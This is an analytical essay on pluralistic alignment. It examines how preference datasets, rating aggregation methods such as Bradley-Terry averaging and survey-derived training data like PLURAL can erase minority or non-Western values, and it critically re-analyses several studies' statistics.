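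Showing raters a few more samples would not help much. If 15% of the sets contain a traditional answer, and every sample is equally likely to be traditional, then each sample has about a 4% chance of being so. A developer would need about 17 samples for an even chance of getting at least one traditional answer, and few raters would read that many answers to an everyday question. Some prompts probably produce traditional answers fairly often and others almost never, so for many prompts even 17 samples would be too few.

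The researchers tried several temperatures and found no consistent relationship between how random the wording was and how varied the values were. For example, four GPT-4o answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all begin with "Of course!" and go on to ask what is on the user's mind. The wording differs a little, but a rater who thinks the user should get back to work has no answer to choose that says so.

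### Asking for four different answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy: prompt the model once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," instead of running it four times. The second answer can then depend on the first. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this prompt, GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinating user included one that suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another that defended a slow conversation as valuable in itself.

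The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not name any of these values, so the models could evidently express them but seldom did by default. If the average figures applied to the message about a loss, and 1,000 raters each saw a different set of four answers, about 600 would have a traditional answer to choose, up from 150, and the other 400 would still have none.

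Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the new sets of answers improved later training. They built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first contained four ordinary samples from one Llama model for each prompt, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained answers from one Llama model given the instruction about diverse values. They used a judge based on GPT-4o to simulate a rater with fixed values, for instance one who always chose the most traditional answer. They then trained models on these choices and checked whether the models had shifted toward the rater's values.

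The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each percentage shows how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target values than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

| Values the judge preferred | One model, ordinary samples | PRISM's original answers | One model, diverse answers |
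|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because they all tended to write the same kind of answer. But asking one model for varied answers made a large difference. It even helped the models learn the secular-rational and self-expression values that their answers already favoured, because a rater who sees four secular answers cannot show whether she prefers secular or religious ones.

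The researchers tried four training methods on two sizes of model, with four target values, and the diverse answers produced the best result in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was the smaller Llama model when it learned survival values from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. With another method, a form of reinforcement learning, the lack of variety in PRISM's original answers led some models to start replying "no" to almost every statement, and the researchers had to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the original model.

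This experiment used no human preferences, because the same kind of AI judge both chose the answers and graded the results. The results are good evidence that PRISM's answers were too alike, though they reveal little about what people want. The judge applied its values far more consistently than any group of people would. If a model could hardly learn such a consistent preference from the original answers, it would probably do no better with the mixed preferences of real raters.

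### Whose idea of tradition the scores measure

The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions combine attitudes that many people would separate. The definition of survival values that Zhang and colleagues gave the judge groups a wish for economic security with ethnocentrism and intolerance. The farmers in Dessu who rated land, irrigation and livestock highly would presumably lean towards survival values, but their ratings don't show how they treat strangers. Traditional values likewise combine family ties with religion, obedience and national pride. An atheist who thinks the user must pay his cousin's school fees, but who dislikes authority and national pride, has no obvious place on that dimension.

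Zhang and colleagues chose these dimensions because they are broad and well known. They argue that a method that cannot detect such large differences in values should not be trusted to detect finer ones. This is a good argument for their criticism of existing data, but it gives less support to their remedy, as they acknowledge, because a method that finds more traditional answers may still miss other values. Some of the survey's answers differed in how individualist or collectivist they were, which is closer to what relatives owe one another, but the main results leave those answers out.

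A related difficulty is that Llama helped write the options, so a traditional answer in the survey is Llama's version of one, approved by researchers at Meta. A devout Brazilian might find it a caricature and pick the balanced answer instead, and her score would then make her look less traditional than she is. The same could happen with the new sampling method, since the answers depend on which values the model treats as diverse. Asking people in each country to write some of the answers would be slower, but it would show what the models leave out.

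The scoring also depends on GPT-4o. On the short answers that the researchers had labelled, it agreed with their labels 80–84% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values, and 88–91% of the time for survival and self-expression. But the models' answers were often much longer than the two or three sentences in the survey, which left more room for phrases that GPT-4o may associate with one set of values. For example, when asked in English to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised its accessibility, inclusivity and role in civic engagement, which a reader in Delhi might not regard as a statement of values.

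When the same Llama model answered in Hindi, it wrote instead about free access to knowledge, accuracy and saving time. Several models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi, while most stayed on the secular-rational and self-expression side in French, Italian and Portuguese. Developers might therefore get more varied answers by generating some in other languages and translating them, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But the Hindi answers may not have suited Hindi speakers better. Indian participants' scores varied as much as everyone else's, so a general move towards tradition would bring a model closer to some of them and further from others.

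Only two of the five countries, Brazil and India, are non-Western, and nobody in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East took part. But the results were similar across countries, so it is hard to describe the missing answers as a failure to represent non-Western people in particular. Religious Americans would also find few traditional answers to choose from. If culture plays a part, it may be in why the models' answers mostly reflect one set of values, which this study did not investigate.

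The results also come from fairly old models. The most recent one with a stated version date is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, who collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers. That supports the general point that models answer alike, but it does not show which values newer models favour. The 41%, 15% and 30% figures should not be applied to current models unless someone repeats the test with them, which would take little work because the prompts and survey answers already exist.

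### The ratings Meta collected

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message in each conversation, raters saw three answers written to express diverse values and one default answer. For later messages, all four answers were meant to be diverse.

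Raters were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, which is almost the reverse of what OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Meta and its supplier still removed more than 350 raters for failing quality checks, but some of these checks were unlikely to exclude anyone for their moral views. In one kind of check, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the four answers would be an essay. The others would be about things like a cruise booking or a recipe.

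Language was a more serious barrier. Raters needed some English to read the instructions, and they had to explain many of their choices in English so that auditors could check them. In India, 69% of the 1,192 raters were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had at least a degree or similar qualification. The researchers also assembled a subset of 775 Indians that was closer to their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, though it too was highly educated. Raters in that subset may have had more varied answers to choose from than anyone in PRISM, but Indians who spoke only Hindi could not have been included.

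The dataset also covers a narrower range of subjects than the message about a loss might suggest. The researchers had Llama write many of the fixed prompts and told it to avoid mental and emotional health, physical health, politics and human rights. Grief would probably count as mental and emotional health, so it would come up mainly when raters raised it in their own prompts. Fixed prompts let different people judge the same answers. At least ten raters did so for 2,582 prompts, so anyone who uses the data can see how far they disagreed. A developer who wants to train a single chatbot must still decide how to handle those disagreements.

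## Averaging away disagreement: a study in Malaysia

Pooling ratings can erase a group's preference without anyone intending it. In the example of the cousin's school fees, answer A advises the user to decline politely and answer B advises him to send half. Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers A 90% of the time, and the other 30% to a group that prefers A only 20% of the time. The pooled share preferring A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

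The Bradley-Terry formula turns 69% into a gap of about 0.8 points in A's favour. Fitted to each group separately, it would give a gap of 2.2 points in A's favour for the larger group and 1.4 points in B's favour for the smaller one, so the pooled score describes neither group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show more generally in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies.

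Further training can turn a modest gap into near certainty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for an ideally trained model. It produces each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 69% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 5. It does not know which group a user belongs to, so at the higher setting it tells nearly everyone to decline, including the people who mostly prefer B.

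Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect using GPT-4 to simulate raters. When two groups with different tastes were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger than the second, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority. Simulated raters divide into much more distinct groups than real people do, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how much it matters in practice.

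### Why a duplicate answer can change the winner

With three or more answers, the result also depends on which other answers are in the candidate set. Suppose a third answer, C, advises paying the whole fee. 70% of raters rank declining first, sending half second and paying the whole fee last. The other 30% rank sending half first, paying the whole fee second and declining last.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited data and complete freedom to set the scores, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often an answer beats a randomly chosen rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same result for raters whose differences the developer cannot see. Here A beats each rival 70% of the time. B beats A 30% of the time and C every time, which averages 65%, so A ranks first.

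Now suppose the model writes answer C twice, in slightly different words. A still wins 70% of its comparisons, but B is now compared with two answers it beats easily, so its average rises to 77%. B now ranks first, although 70% of raters still prefer A to B. Language models often produce the same advice in several wordings, so Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for reward models.

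Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the scores. The scores then rank answers by how many of these votes they win. This would keep A first in both cases, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore determine what advice the model learns to give.

### Twenty Malaysians and 107 prompts

Malaysia has several large ethnic groups, religions and languages, and Chua and colleagues chose it to study how pooling affects judgments in such a country. As an example of the problem, they use the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rule that keeps one winning answer would probably keep 1957 and drop 1963, which matters in Sabah. The example is not one of the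 study's results, and a good answer could give both dates.

Chua and colleagues took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had a language model turn them into prompts. They gave three models separate instructions to agree with the user, disagree, or set out both sides, though the models did not always comply. Each prompt went to three participants chosen at random from a group of twenty. They marked each of the three answers as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context and gave a short reason. They could accept all the answers or none.

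In 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three raters accepted them. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the rest. It would also change which answers look popular:

| Position of the answer | Prompts won under a single-winner rule | Prompts with majority support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
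| C | 14 | 73 |

By the first count, A is four times as successful as C, but by the second they are nearly level. Much of the difference probably comes from ties. In 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, and Chua and colleagues do not say how they picked a winner. If they chose the earlier letter, A would have won all its ties and C none. Consistent with this, winning C answers averaged 2.8 acceptances out of three, compared with 2.6 for winning A answers.

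A real reward model would not discard the runners-up either, because it gives every answer a score. Two answers that people accept equally often could get similar scores, and the trained model could go on producing both. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate the whole training process. Their stronger point is that a rater who finds two answers equally acceptable must still pick one in an ordinary comparison, and that answer is recorded as the winner whether or not she preferred it.

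### What coin tosses would produce

Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign that several valid ways of judging coexist in Malaysia. They do not compare it with what chance would produce, but their published totals make that possible. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. Suppose that each judgment had an independent 65% chance of being "acceptable", whatever the answer said and whoever judged it.

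Call that probability p, so p = 0.649. An answer has majority support if two or three of its raters accept it, which happens with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.717

A prompt has at least two such answers with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.805

Coin tosses would therefore produce two or more majority-supported answers in about 80% of prompts, or 86 of the 107. The study found 85. Its other totals are close to chance as well:

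| | Found | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-supported answers | 85 | 86 |
| Prompts with exactly one | 21 | 18 |
| Prompts with none | 1 | 2 |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers | 23 | 20 |
| Times a rater accepted more than one answer to a prompt (out of 321) | 225 | 230 |

If ties go to the earlier letter, the same coin tosses also give A, B and C about 56, 31 and 19 wins, much like the study's 57, 36 and 14. Chance and the tie rule could therefore explain A's large lead without any influence from Malaysian culture or even the content of the answers.

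Chua and colleagues checked whether some participants were accepting answers indiscriminately. They found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, and that between 71% and 100% of each person's acceptances went to answers with majority support. But raters deciding at random would also pass this test. Once one of them had accepted an answer, the chance that at least one of the other two also accepted it, giving it a majority, would be 88%, however many other answers the first rater accepted.

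The 79% would look much the same with or without cultural differences, so it cannot be evidence of them. When raters accept two-thirds of what they see, most prompts will have several acceptable answers. Three competent replies about how to descale a kettle might get a similar result. Telling participants that there was no single correct answer may also have encouraged them to be generous. This doesn't mean that they were guessing, since people with careful reasons for every judgment could produce the same totals.

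Giving the same prompts to people outside Malaysia would have helped, but the study didn't do this. Researchers could also check whether each participant keeps accepting the same kind of answer, which would not happen if participants were choosing at random. For instance, someone who approves of a religious argument about work might also approve of one about schools.

### What the written reasons add

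The participants' reasons are better evidence that they responded to the content of the answers rather than choosing at random. One prompt was about a proverb from a *kampung*, or village. All three raters accepted an answer that gave practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, two raters accepted an answer because it explained the tension between national identity and the way businesses communicate.

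However, Chua and colleagues report only four such cases, which they chose as illustrations, and raters in any country could have given some of the reasons. For example, raters liked one answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle with career obligations and offered realistic options.

The four cases also contain less disagreement than they first appear to. In each one, all three raters accepted the winning answer, including the two who also accepted a discarded one. Those two were individuals who saw more than one good way to reply, not two communities with incompatible views. A model that gave only the winning answer would still have satisfied everyone. They would lose variety, but that is a smaller loss than the one suffered by the 30% in the school-fees example.

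A national survey cited by Chua and colleagues gives clearer evidence of group disagreement. In 2024 the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, asked young people about privileges for Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A reward model trained on the pooled answers would score the two positions almost equally, even though most people in each group preferred opposite ones.

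The Malaysian study could not test for such differences in its own data. It had five Malay, nine Chinese, two Indian and four indigenous participants. It assigned prompts without regard to background, so a question about Sabah might have gone to three people from Kuala Lumpur.

### How the treatment of disagreement changes a model

Chua and colleagues did not train a model, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and on 85% of answers they did not all give the same rating.

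The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven fairly small models on each version. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of the new models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the untrained versions:

| What the researchers did with the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
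| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues stress that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement is useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The second row of the table casts doubt on that explanation. Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer and so hides all disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This is what one would expect if the raters shared roughly the same idea of toxicity but applied it imprecisely, because averaging imprecise measurements reduces their error. Three people rating on a five-point scale also often choose three different ratings, and the researchers broke these ties at random. That may be why majority voting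 did little better than using one person's rating.

The amount of data differed too. Only about 15% of the 1,761 answers had unanimous ratings, so the last version had roughly 260 examples, while the first used all 5,475 ratings. The poor result in the bottom row may be mostly due to a shortage of examples.

Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five options, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. They made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-option version, which again reduced the data. Even so, the results are a reason for developers to be careful about reducing a graded judgment to a yes or no.

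These experiments provide little direct evidence about non-Western raters. Germany and the United States are both WEIRD, as the researchers acknowledge, and their raters did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities once the analysis controlled for age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, a difference that a developer who balanced raters only by country would have missed.

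### Alternatives to a single average

Return to the two groups and the school fees. One way to compare methods is to ask how often each group's members would get the answer they prefer:

| Method | Group of 70% | Group of 30% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that always gives A | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| One model that gives A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate model for each group | 90% | 80% | 87% |

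Separate models look best by this measure, but the developer must know which group a user belongs to, and guessing from nationality would impose a stereotype on anyone who disagrees with most people from their country. Members of the same group also disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group they studied, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model trained on data from only women, or only conservatives, would still average away a good deal of disagreement.

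It is also hard to judge whether separate models serve their groups well. The models that Ali and colleagues trained on White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. But GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores may have reflected the White participants' idea of emotional awareness. To check this, the researchers would have had to ask Black users which model's responses showed a better understanding of them.

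The middle row of the table comes from a rule that protects the worst-off group. The model gives each answer half the time, which is the best a single model can do for whichever group it serves less well. This raises the smaller group from 20% to 50% but lowers the larger group from 90% to 50%, and fewer people overall get what they prefer. Whether that is fair depends partly on what is at stake, and the tradeoff is easier to defend when the majority loses a preferred tone than when it loses advice it considers morally right.

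Chakraborty and colleagues built a training method on this principle. It first groups raters by their choices rather than their nationality, placing each rater in the group whose reward model best predicts those choices. It then repeatedly adjusts the language model in favour of whichever group currently has the lowest score. In one test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced cheerful, long reviews, and the new method produced cheerful, short ones. But a review can easily be both, so neither group had to give anything up, whereas people who disagree about whether to pay the cousin can't both get what they want.

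The method also requires identifying which group is worst off. Preference comparisons cannot show this, because they reveal only the gaps between scores within each group, so someone has to decide how to line up the groups' scales. A small group with extreme demands could also gain a great deal of influence, because it would nearly always be the least satisfied.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, when they choose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the replies. Developers can use the theory to work out what each rule does, such as whether a duplicate answer can change the winner, but some rules still disregard minority preferences. For example, Halpern and colleagues describe a method called Nash learning,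 which finds a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, instead of using a single score. If A and B were the only options, it would choose A every time, because 69% of raters prefer A.

Chua and colleagues would instead keep the whole set of acceptable answers, though they do not propose a way to train a model on it. This works for the independence question, where one reply can give both dates. It helps the man with the savings less, because he still has to choose after hearing the case for each option. A developer who wants to weigh the views of whole countries on such questions also needs far more than twenty people. The largest existing collections of these views are international surveys, which were not designed for training AI.

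## World value surveys turned into training data

Interviewers for international surveys have spent decades asking people face to face about religion, work, family and how children should behave. AI researchers first used the answers to evaluate models. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They found that an Anthropic model answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. They warned that anyone who relies on such surveys inherits their assumptions.

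Survey answers cannot be used to train a chatbot as they stand. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes that respondents mark a position on a scale, whereas preference training needs a question with ranked answers. To convert survey data into this format, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, use language models to invent the questions and write the answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another project that turns survey records into detailed personas for testing models, so weaknesses in the surveys can affect tests as well as training data.

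### How a survey answer becomes a training pair

PLURAL starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart for 2017–2022 and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Agarwal and colleagues sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about how people see the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services.

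They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. The countries include Sweden, the United States, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia and Venezuela. Zimbabwe is the only one in Africa, and none is Arab.

For each person and each group of questions, a language model receives the person's demographic profile, the questions and their answers. It writes five situations in which this person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with a preferred answer that follows the survey response and a dispreferred answer that contradicts it. A further prompt expands both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. Multiplying 100 people by 41 groups and five situations gives 20,500 pairs per country, or 410,000 in all, though Agarwal and colleagues put the total at roughly 500,000.

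One of the respondents is a Brazilian woman in her fifties who left school after lower secondary education. In the training data, she asks whether to join an unofficial strike at a factory that has had two accidents in a month. The preferred answer is that she should stay out of it, protect her job and report the danger through official channels. She had presumably told an interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike. But the language model generated the accidents, and nobody asked her what she would do if colleagues were getting hurt.

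Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and judged 98% faithful to the direction of the respondent's answers. They also found a few mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The check shows that the models read the survey correctly, but not whether respondents would agree with the advice, which none of them saw. The models also had instructions to take sides and avoid sounding neutral, so even someone who chose the middle of a scale may appear in the data with a firm opinion.

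### What training on PLURAL changed

Agarwal and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train separate copies of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the copies with GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as how much it rewards performance. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether a boss should pay equal bonuses or reward merit. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to rate every answer from 1 to 7, then measured the average gap between each model's scores and its country's GLOBE scores.

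Training reduced this gap in all five countries, by 15.7% for Japan and up to 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.304 points to 0.943. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the gap by 1.4% to 6.3%.

The five trained models were much more alike than the five countries. Pairs of countries differed by an average of 0.494 points per dimension, while pairs of models differed by 0.089, about 18% as much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the training method, since a model trained to imitate the preferred answers kept up to 30% of the variation.

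Their figures also imply that much of the improvement depended little on which country's data was used. The gap between a model trained on Zimbabwean data and India's scores cannot exceed the Indian model's gap plus the distance between the two models. If that distance is average, the gap is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is still 21% smaller than the original model's. Training on Zimbabwean data would then have produced at least three-quarters of India's improvement. The models may have learned something common to all five countries, or a more decisive way of answering. Scoring each model against the other four countries would show how much of the gain was specific to each country.

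The survey seems to have helped. When the researchers trained a model for India on the same number of examples built from invented personas, the gap fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for PLURAL. But the personas didn't include the survey's questions, so the questions may have helped more than Indians' answers did. Shuffling only the answers among respondents in different countries would separate the two effects.

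The researchers also showed pairs of answers to 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table gives the estimated chance that they picked the PLURAL model's answer:

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested |

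The Brazilian figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The test used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use. A typical answer may also be one that few people want. Participants also said which answer fitted their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues did not report the results because they thought the sample was too small to represent a country. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society values harmony, but that they cared more about individual expression.

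### When people compare themselves with their neighbours

Suppose adults in a hill town give their parents 30% of what they earn, on average, and adults in a port city give 5%. An interviewer asks people in both places how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I do my duty to my family". Everyone judges by local standards. Giving the usual local share earns a 5, and every five percentage points above or below it moves the answer by one point, as far as the scale allows:

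answer = 5 + (share given − usual local share)/5

The average answer is 5 in both places, although people in the hill town give six times as much as people in the port. A man in the hill town who gives 20% answers 3, and a woman in the port who gives 10% answers 6. A language model writing advice from those numbers would make him seem less devoted to his parents than she is to hers. PLURAL would probably exclude this statement because it describes a person's own conduct, but people may also use local standards when they say how important family is to them.

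Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, called this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale is a row of graded options, such as degrees of agreement.) They asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan about 23 statements on independence and obligations to others. On balance, the academics thought that the Japanese put more weight on obligations and North Americans on independence. But when the researchers reviewed 76 comparisons of East Asians and North Americans on such questionnaires, only 42 went in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce.

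They then gave a questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. The usual version only weakly supported the experts' view. The expected differences became large when participants were asked to compare themselves with people from the other country. When they compared themselves with compatriots instead, the difference in independence disappeared and the Canadians appeared more concerned with relationships than the Japanese.

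Participants might have been repeating stereotypes, so Heine and colleagues also analysed answers from about 1,700 people, mostly students, who had not been told whom to compare themselves with. Within Canada, people of Asian descent scored lower on independence and higher on concern for others than people of European descent. Within Japan, people who had never lived in the West differed in the same way from those who had. These differences were small, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers compared all the Canadians with all the Japanese, and the Canadians scored higher on both scales. A habit of agreeing with everything could raise both scores, but it would not remove the expected difference between the two.

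Kusano and Jami (2025) dispute the effect in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*. If people judged their social position only against their compatriots, a country's average rating should be unrelated to its wealth. But in three large international datasets, people in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher. Kusano and Jami conclude that most people understand "middle class" in much the same way everywhere.

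This is good evidence against the idea that people use only local standards, though Heine and colleagues did not claim that they do. It may also apply more to wealth, which people can see and count, than to duty. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, however, national averages of self-reported conscientiousness did not match behavioural and demographic signs of it, whereas beliefs about national character did. If people in the hill town relied partly on local standards and partly on a common one, their average would be higher than the port's, but the survey would still understate the difference.

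### Answering styles, translation and unequal scales

People also differ in how they use a scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe a tendency to agree with any statement and a tendency to choose the extreme options. Someone who tends to agree might accept both "A son must support his parents" and "A son's own children come first", and a researcher who looked at only one answer would misread him. Heine and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) of students in East Asia and North America as evidence of a tendency to answer near the middle.

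Western respondents can be the source of the distortion. According to Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020), Americans' tendency to rate themselves favourably distorted a comparison with Japan. After a correction for this tendency, the Japanese scored higher on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience, and lower on agreeableness.

Answering styles also weaken one of the checks on PLURAL. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated text, compared with 20% for random guessing. They take this as evidence that PLURAL preserves differences in values. But if people in one country often chose the middle option and people in another chose the extremes, the program could tell the two groups apart even if their values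 were the same.

Translation adds another difficulty. A common safeguard is back-translation, which Richard Brislin described in 1970. One person translates a question, another translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches plain mistakes, but a word for "respect" may translate back correctly even if it also implies obedience in one of the languages. PLURAL's training text is all in English, so a Zimbabwean who answered in Shona may have responded to a slightly different idea from the one the language model developed into advice.

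All these problems can break the measurement invariance that comparisons between groups depend on. In the simplest statistical test, researchers suppose that

answer = a + b × (the thing they want to measure)

and check whether a and b are the same everywhere. In the hill town and the port, b is 0.2, because an extra five percentage points of income always adds one point. But a is −1 in the hill town and 4 in the port. Researchers can therefore compare neighbours within either place, but they cannot compare the two averages.

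Such failures can reverse a ranking. King and colleagues quote Amartya Sen's comparison of two Indian states. Kerala had the highest life expectancy in India but also the highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, where people died younger and had far worse medical care, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala, so someone who took the answers literally would conclude that Americans needed doctors more than people in Bihar did.

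### How researchers try to repair the scales

King and colleagues propose that respondents also rate several invented people on the same scale. To measure political influence, they wrote short descriptions, known as anchoring vignettes, of people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win and fix the problem, while Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much influence each person has over the government, and how much they have themselves. Because every respondent reads the same descriptions, differences in how they rate the invented people show differences in how they use the scale.

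Suppose interviewers in the hill town and the port describe Daniel, who gives his parents 10% of his income. By the earlier formula, people in the hill town rate him 1 and people in the port rate him 6. The average person in both places still answers 5, which is four points above Daniel's rating in the hill town and one point below it in the port. Researchers can recover the difference hidden in the raw scores by comparing people's own answers with their ratings of Daniel.

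The method works only if people judge Daniel by the standard they apply to themselves, which modest people may not do. They must also understand his situation in the same way. If sons in the hill town live with their parents, a son who merely sends money may seem to have abandoned them. More basically, King and colleagues require that the thing being measured have a consistent meaning in each culture. The extra questions are also expensive, since King and colleagues usually recommend five to seven vignettes for each topic. In Salomon, Tandon and Murray's *Comparability of self rated health* (2004), a survey in six Asian and Middle Eastern countries, 3,012 people rated their own health but only 406 rated the vignettes.

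An easier correction is centring, in which researchers subtract each person's average answer from each of their answers. Someone who rates family 7 and work 5 then looks the same as someone who rates them 5 and 3. This removes a habit of giving high ratings, but it also erases any real difference between a person who cares a great deal about everything and one who cares about little. It would not help with the hill town and the port. If people in both places also averaged 5 on all the other questions, centring would give both a score of zero for family duty.

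Invariance tests can show that averages should not be compared, but they may miss a bias that affects every question equally. If people in the hill town judge money, visits and nursing care by stricter standards than people in the port, all three answers shift together, and the test may not detect the difference in standards. King and colleagues identify a similar flaw in checking each question against the average of the others. This method assumes that the other questions are unbiased, even though each of them is also being tested for bias.

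Some psychologists think researchers rely on these tests too much. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that the tests are rarely appropriate for comparing societies, and recommends checking whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. The ratings of social class meet that standard but the ratings of conscientiousness don't, so researchers would have to check each topic separately.

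Agarwal and colleagues do not report using vignettes, centring or invariance tests for PLURAL. Vignettes would have required extra questions at the original interviews, but the researchers could still try centring and invariance tests, which need only the existing answers. PLURAL offers some protection because the language model receives related answers together, such as how important a person considers family, work and leisure, and can infer priorities from the differences between them. The model is also given the respondent's country, so it might adjust for local customs of supporting parents. But any such adjustment would come from what the model had already learned about Zimbabwe or Japan, which the survey was supposed to replace with what people there said.

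### What surveys offer that online ratings lack

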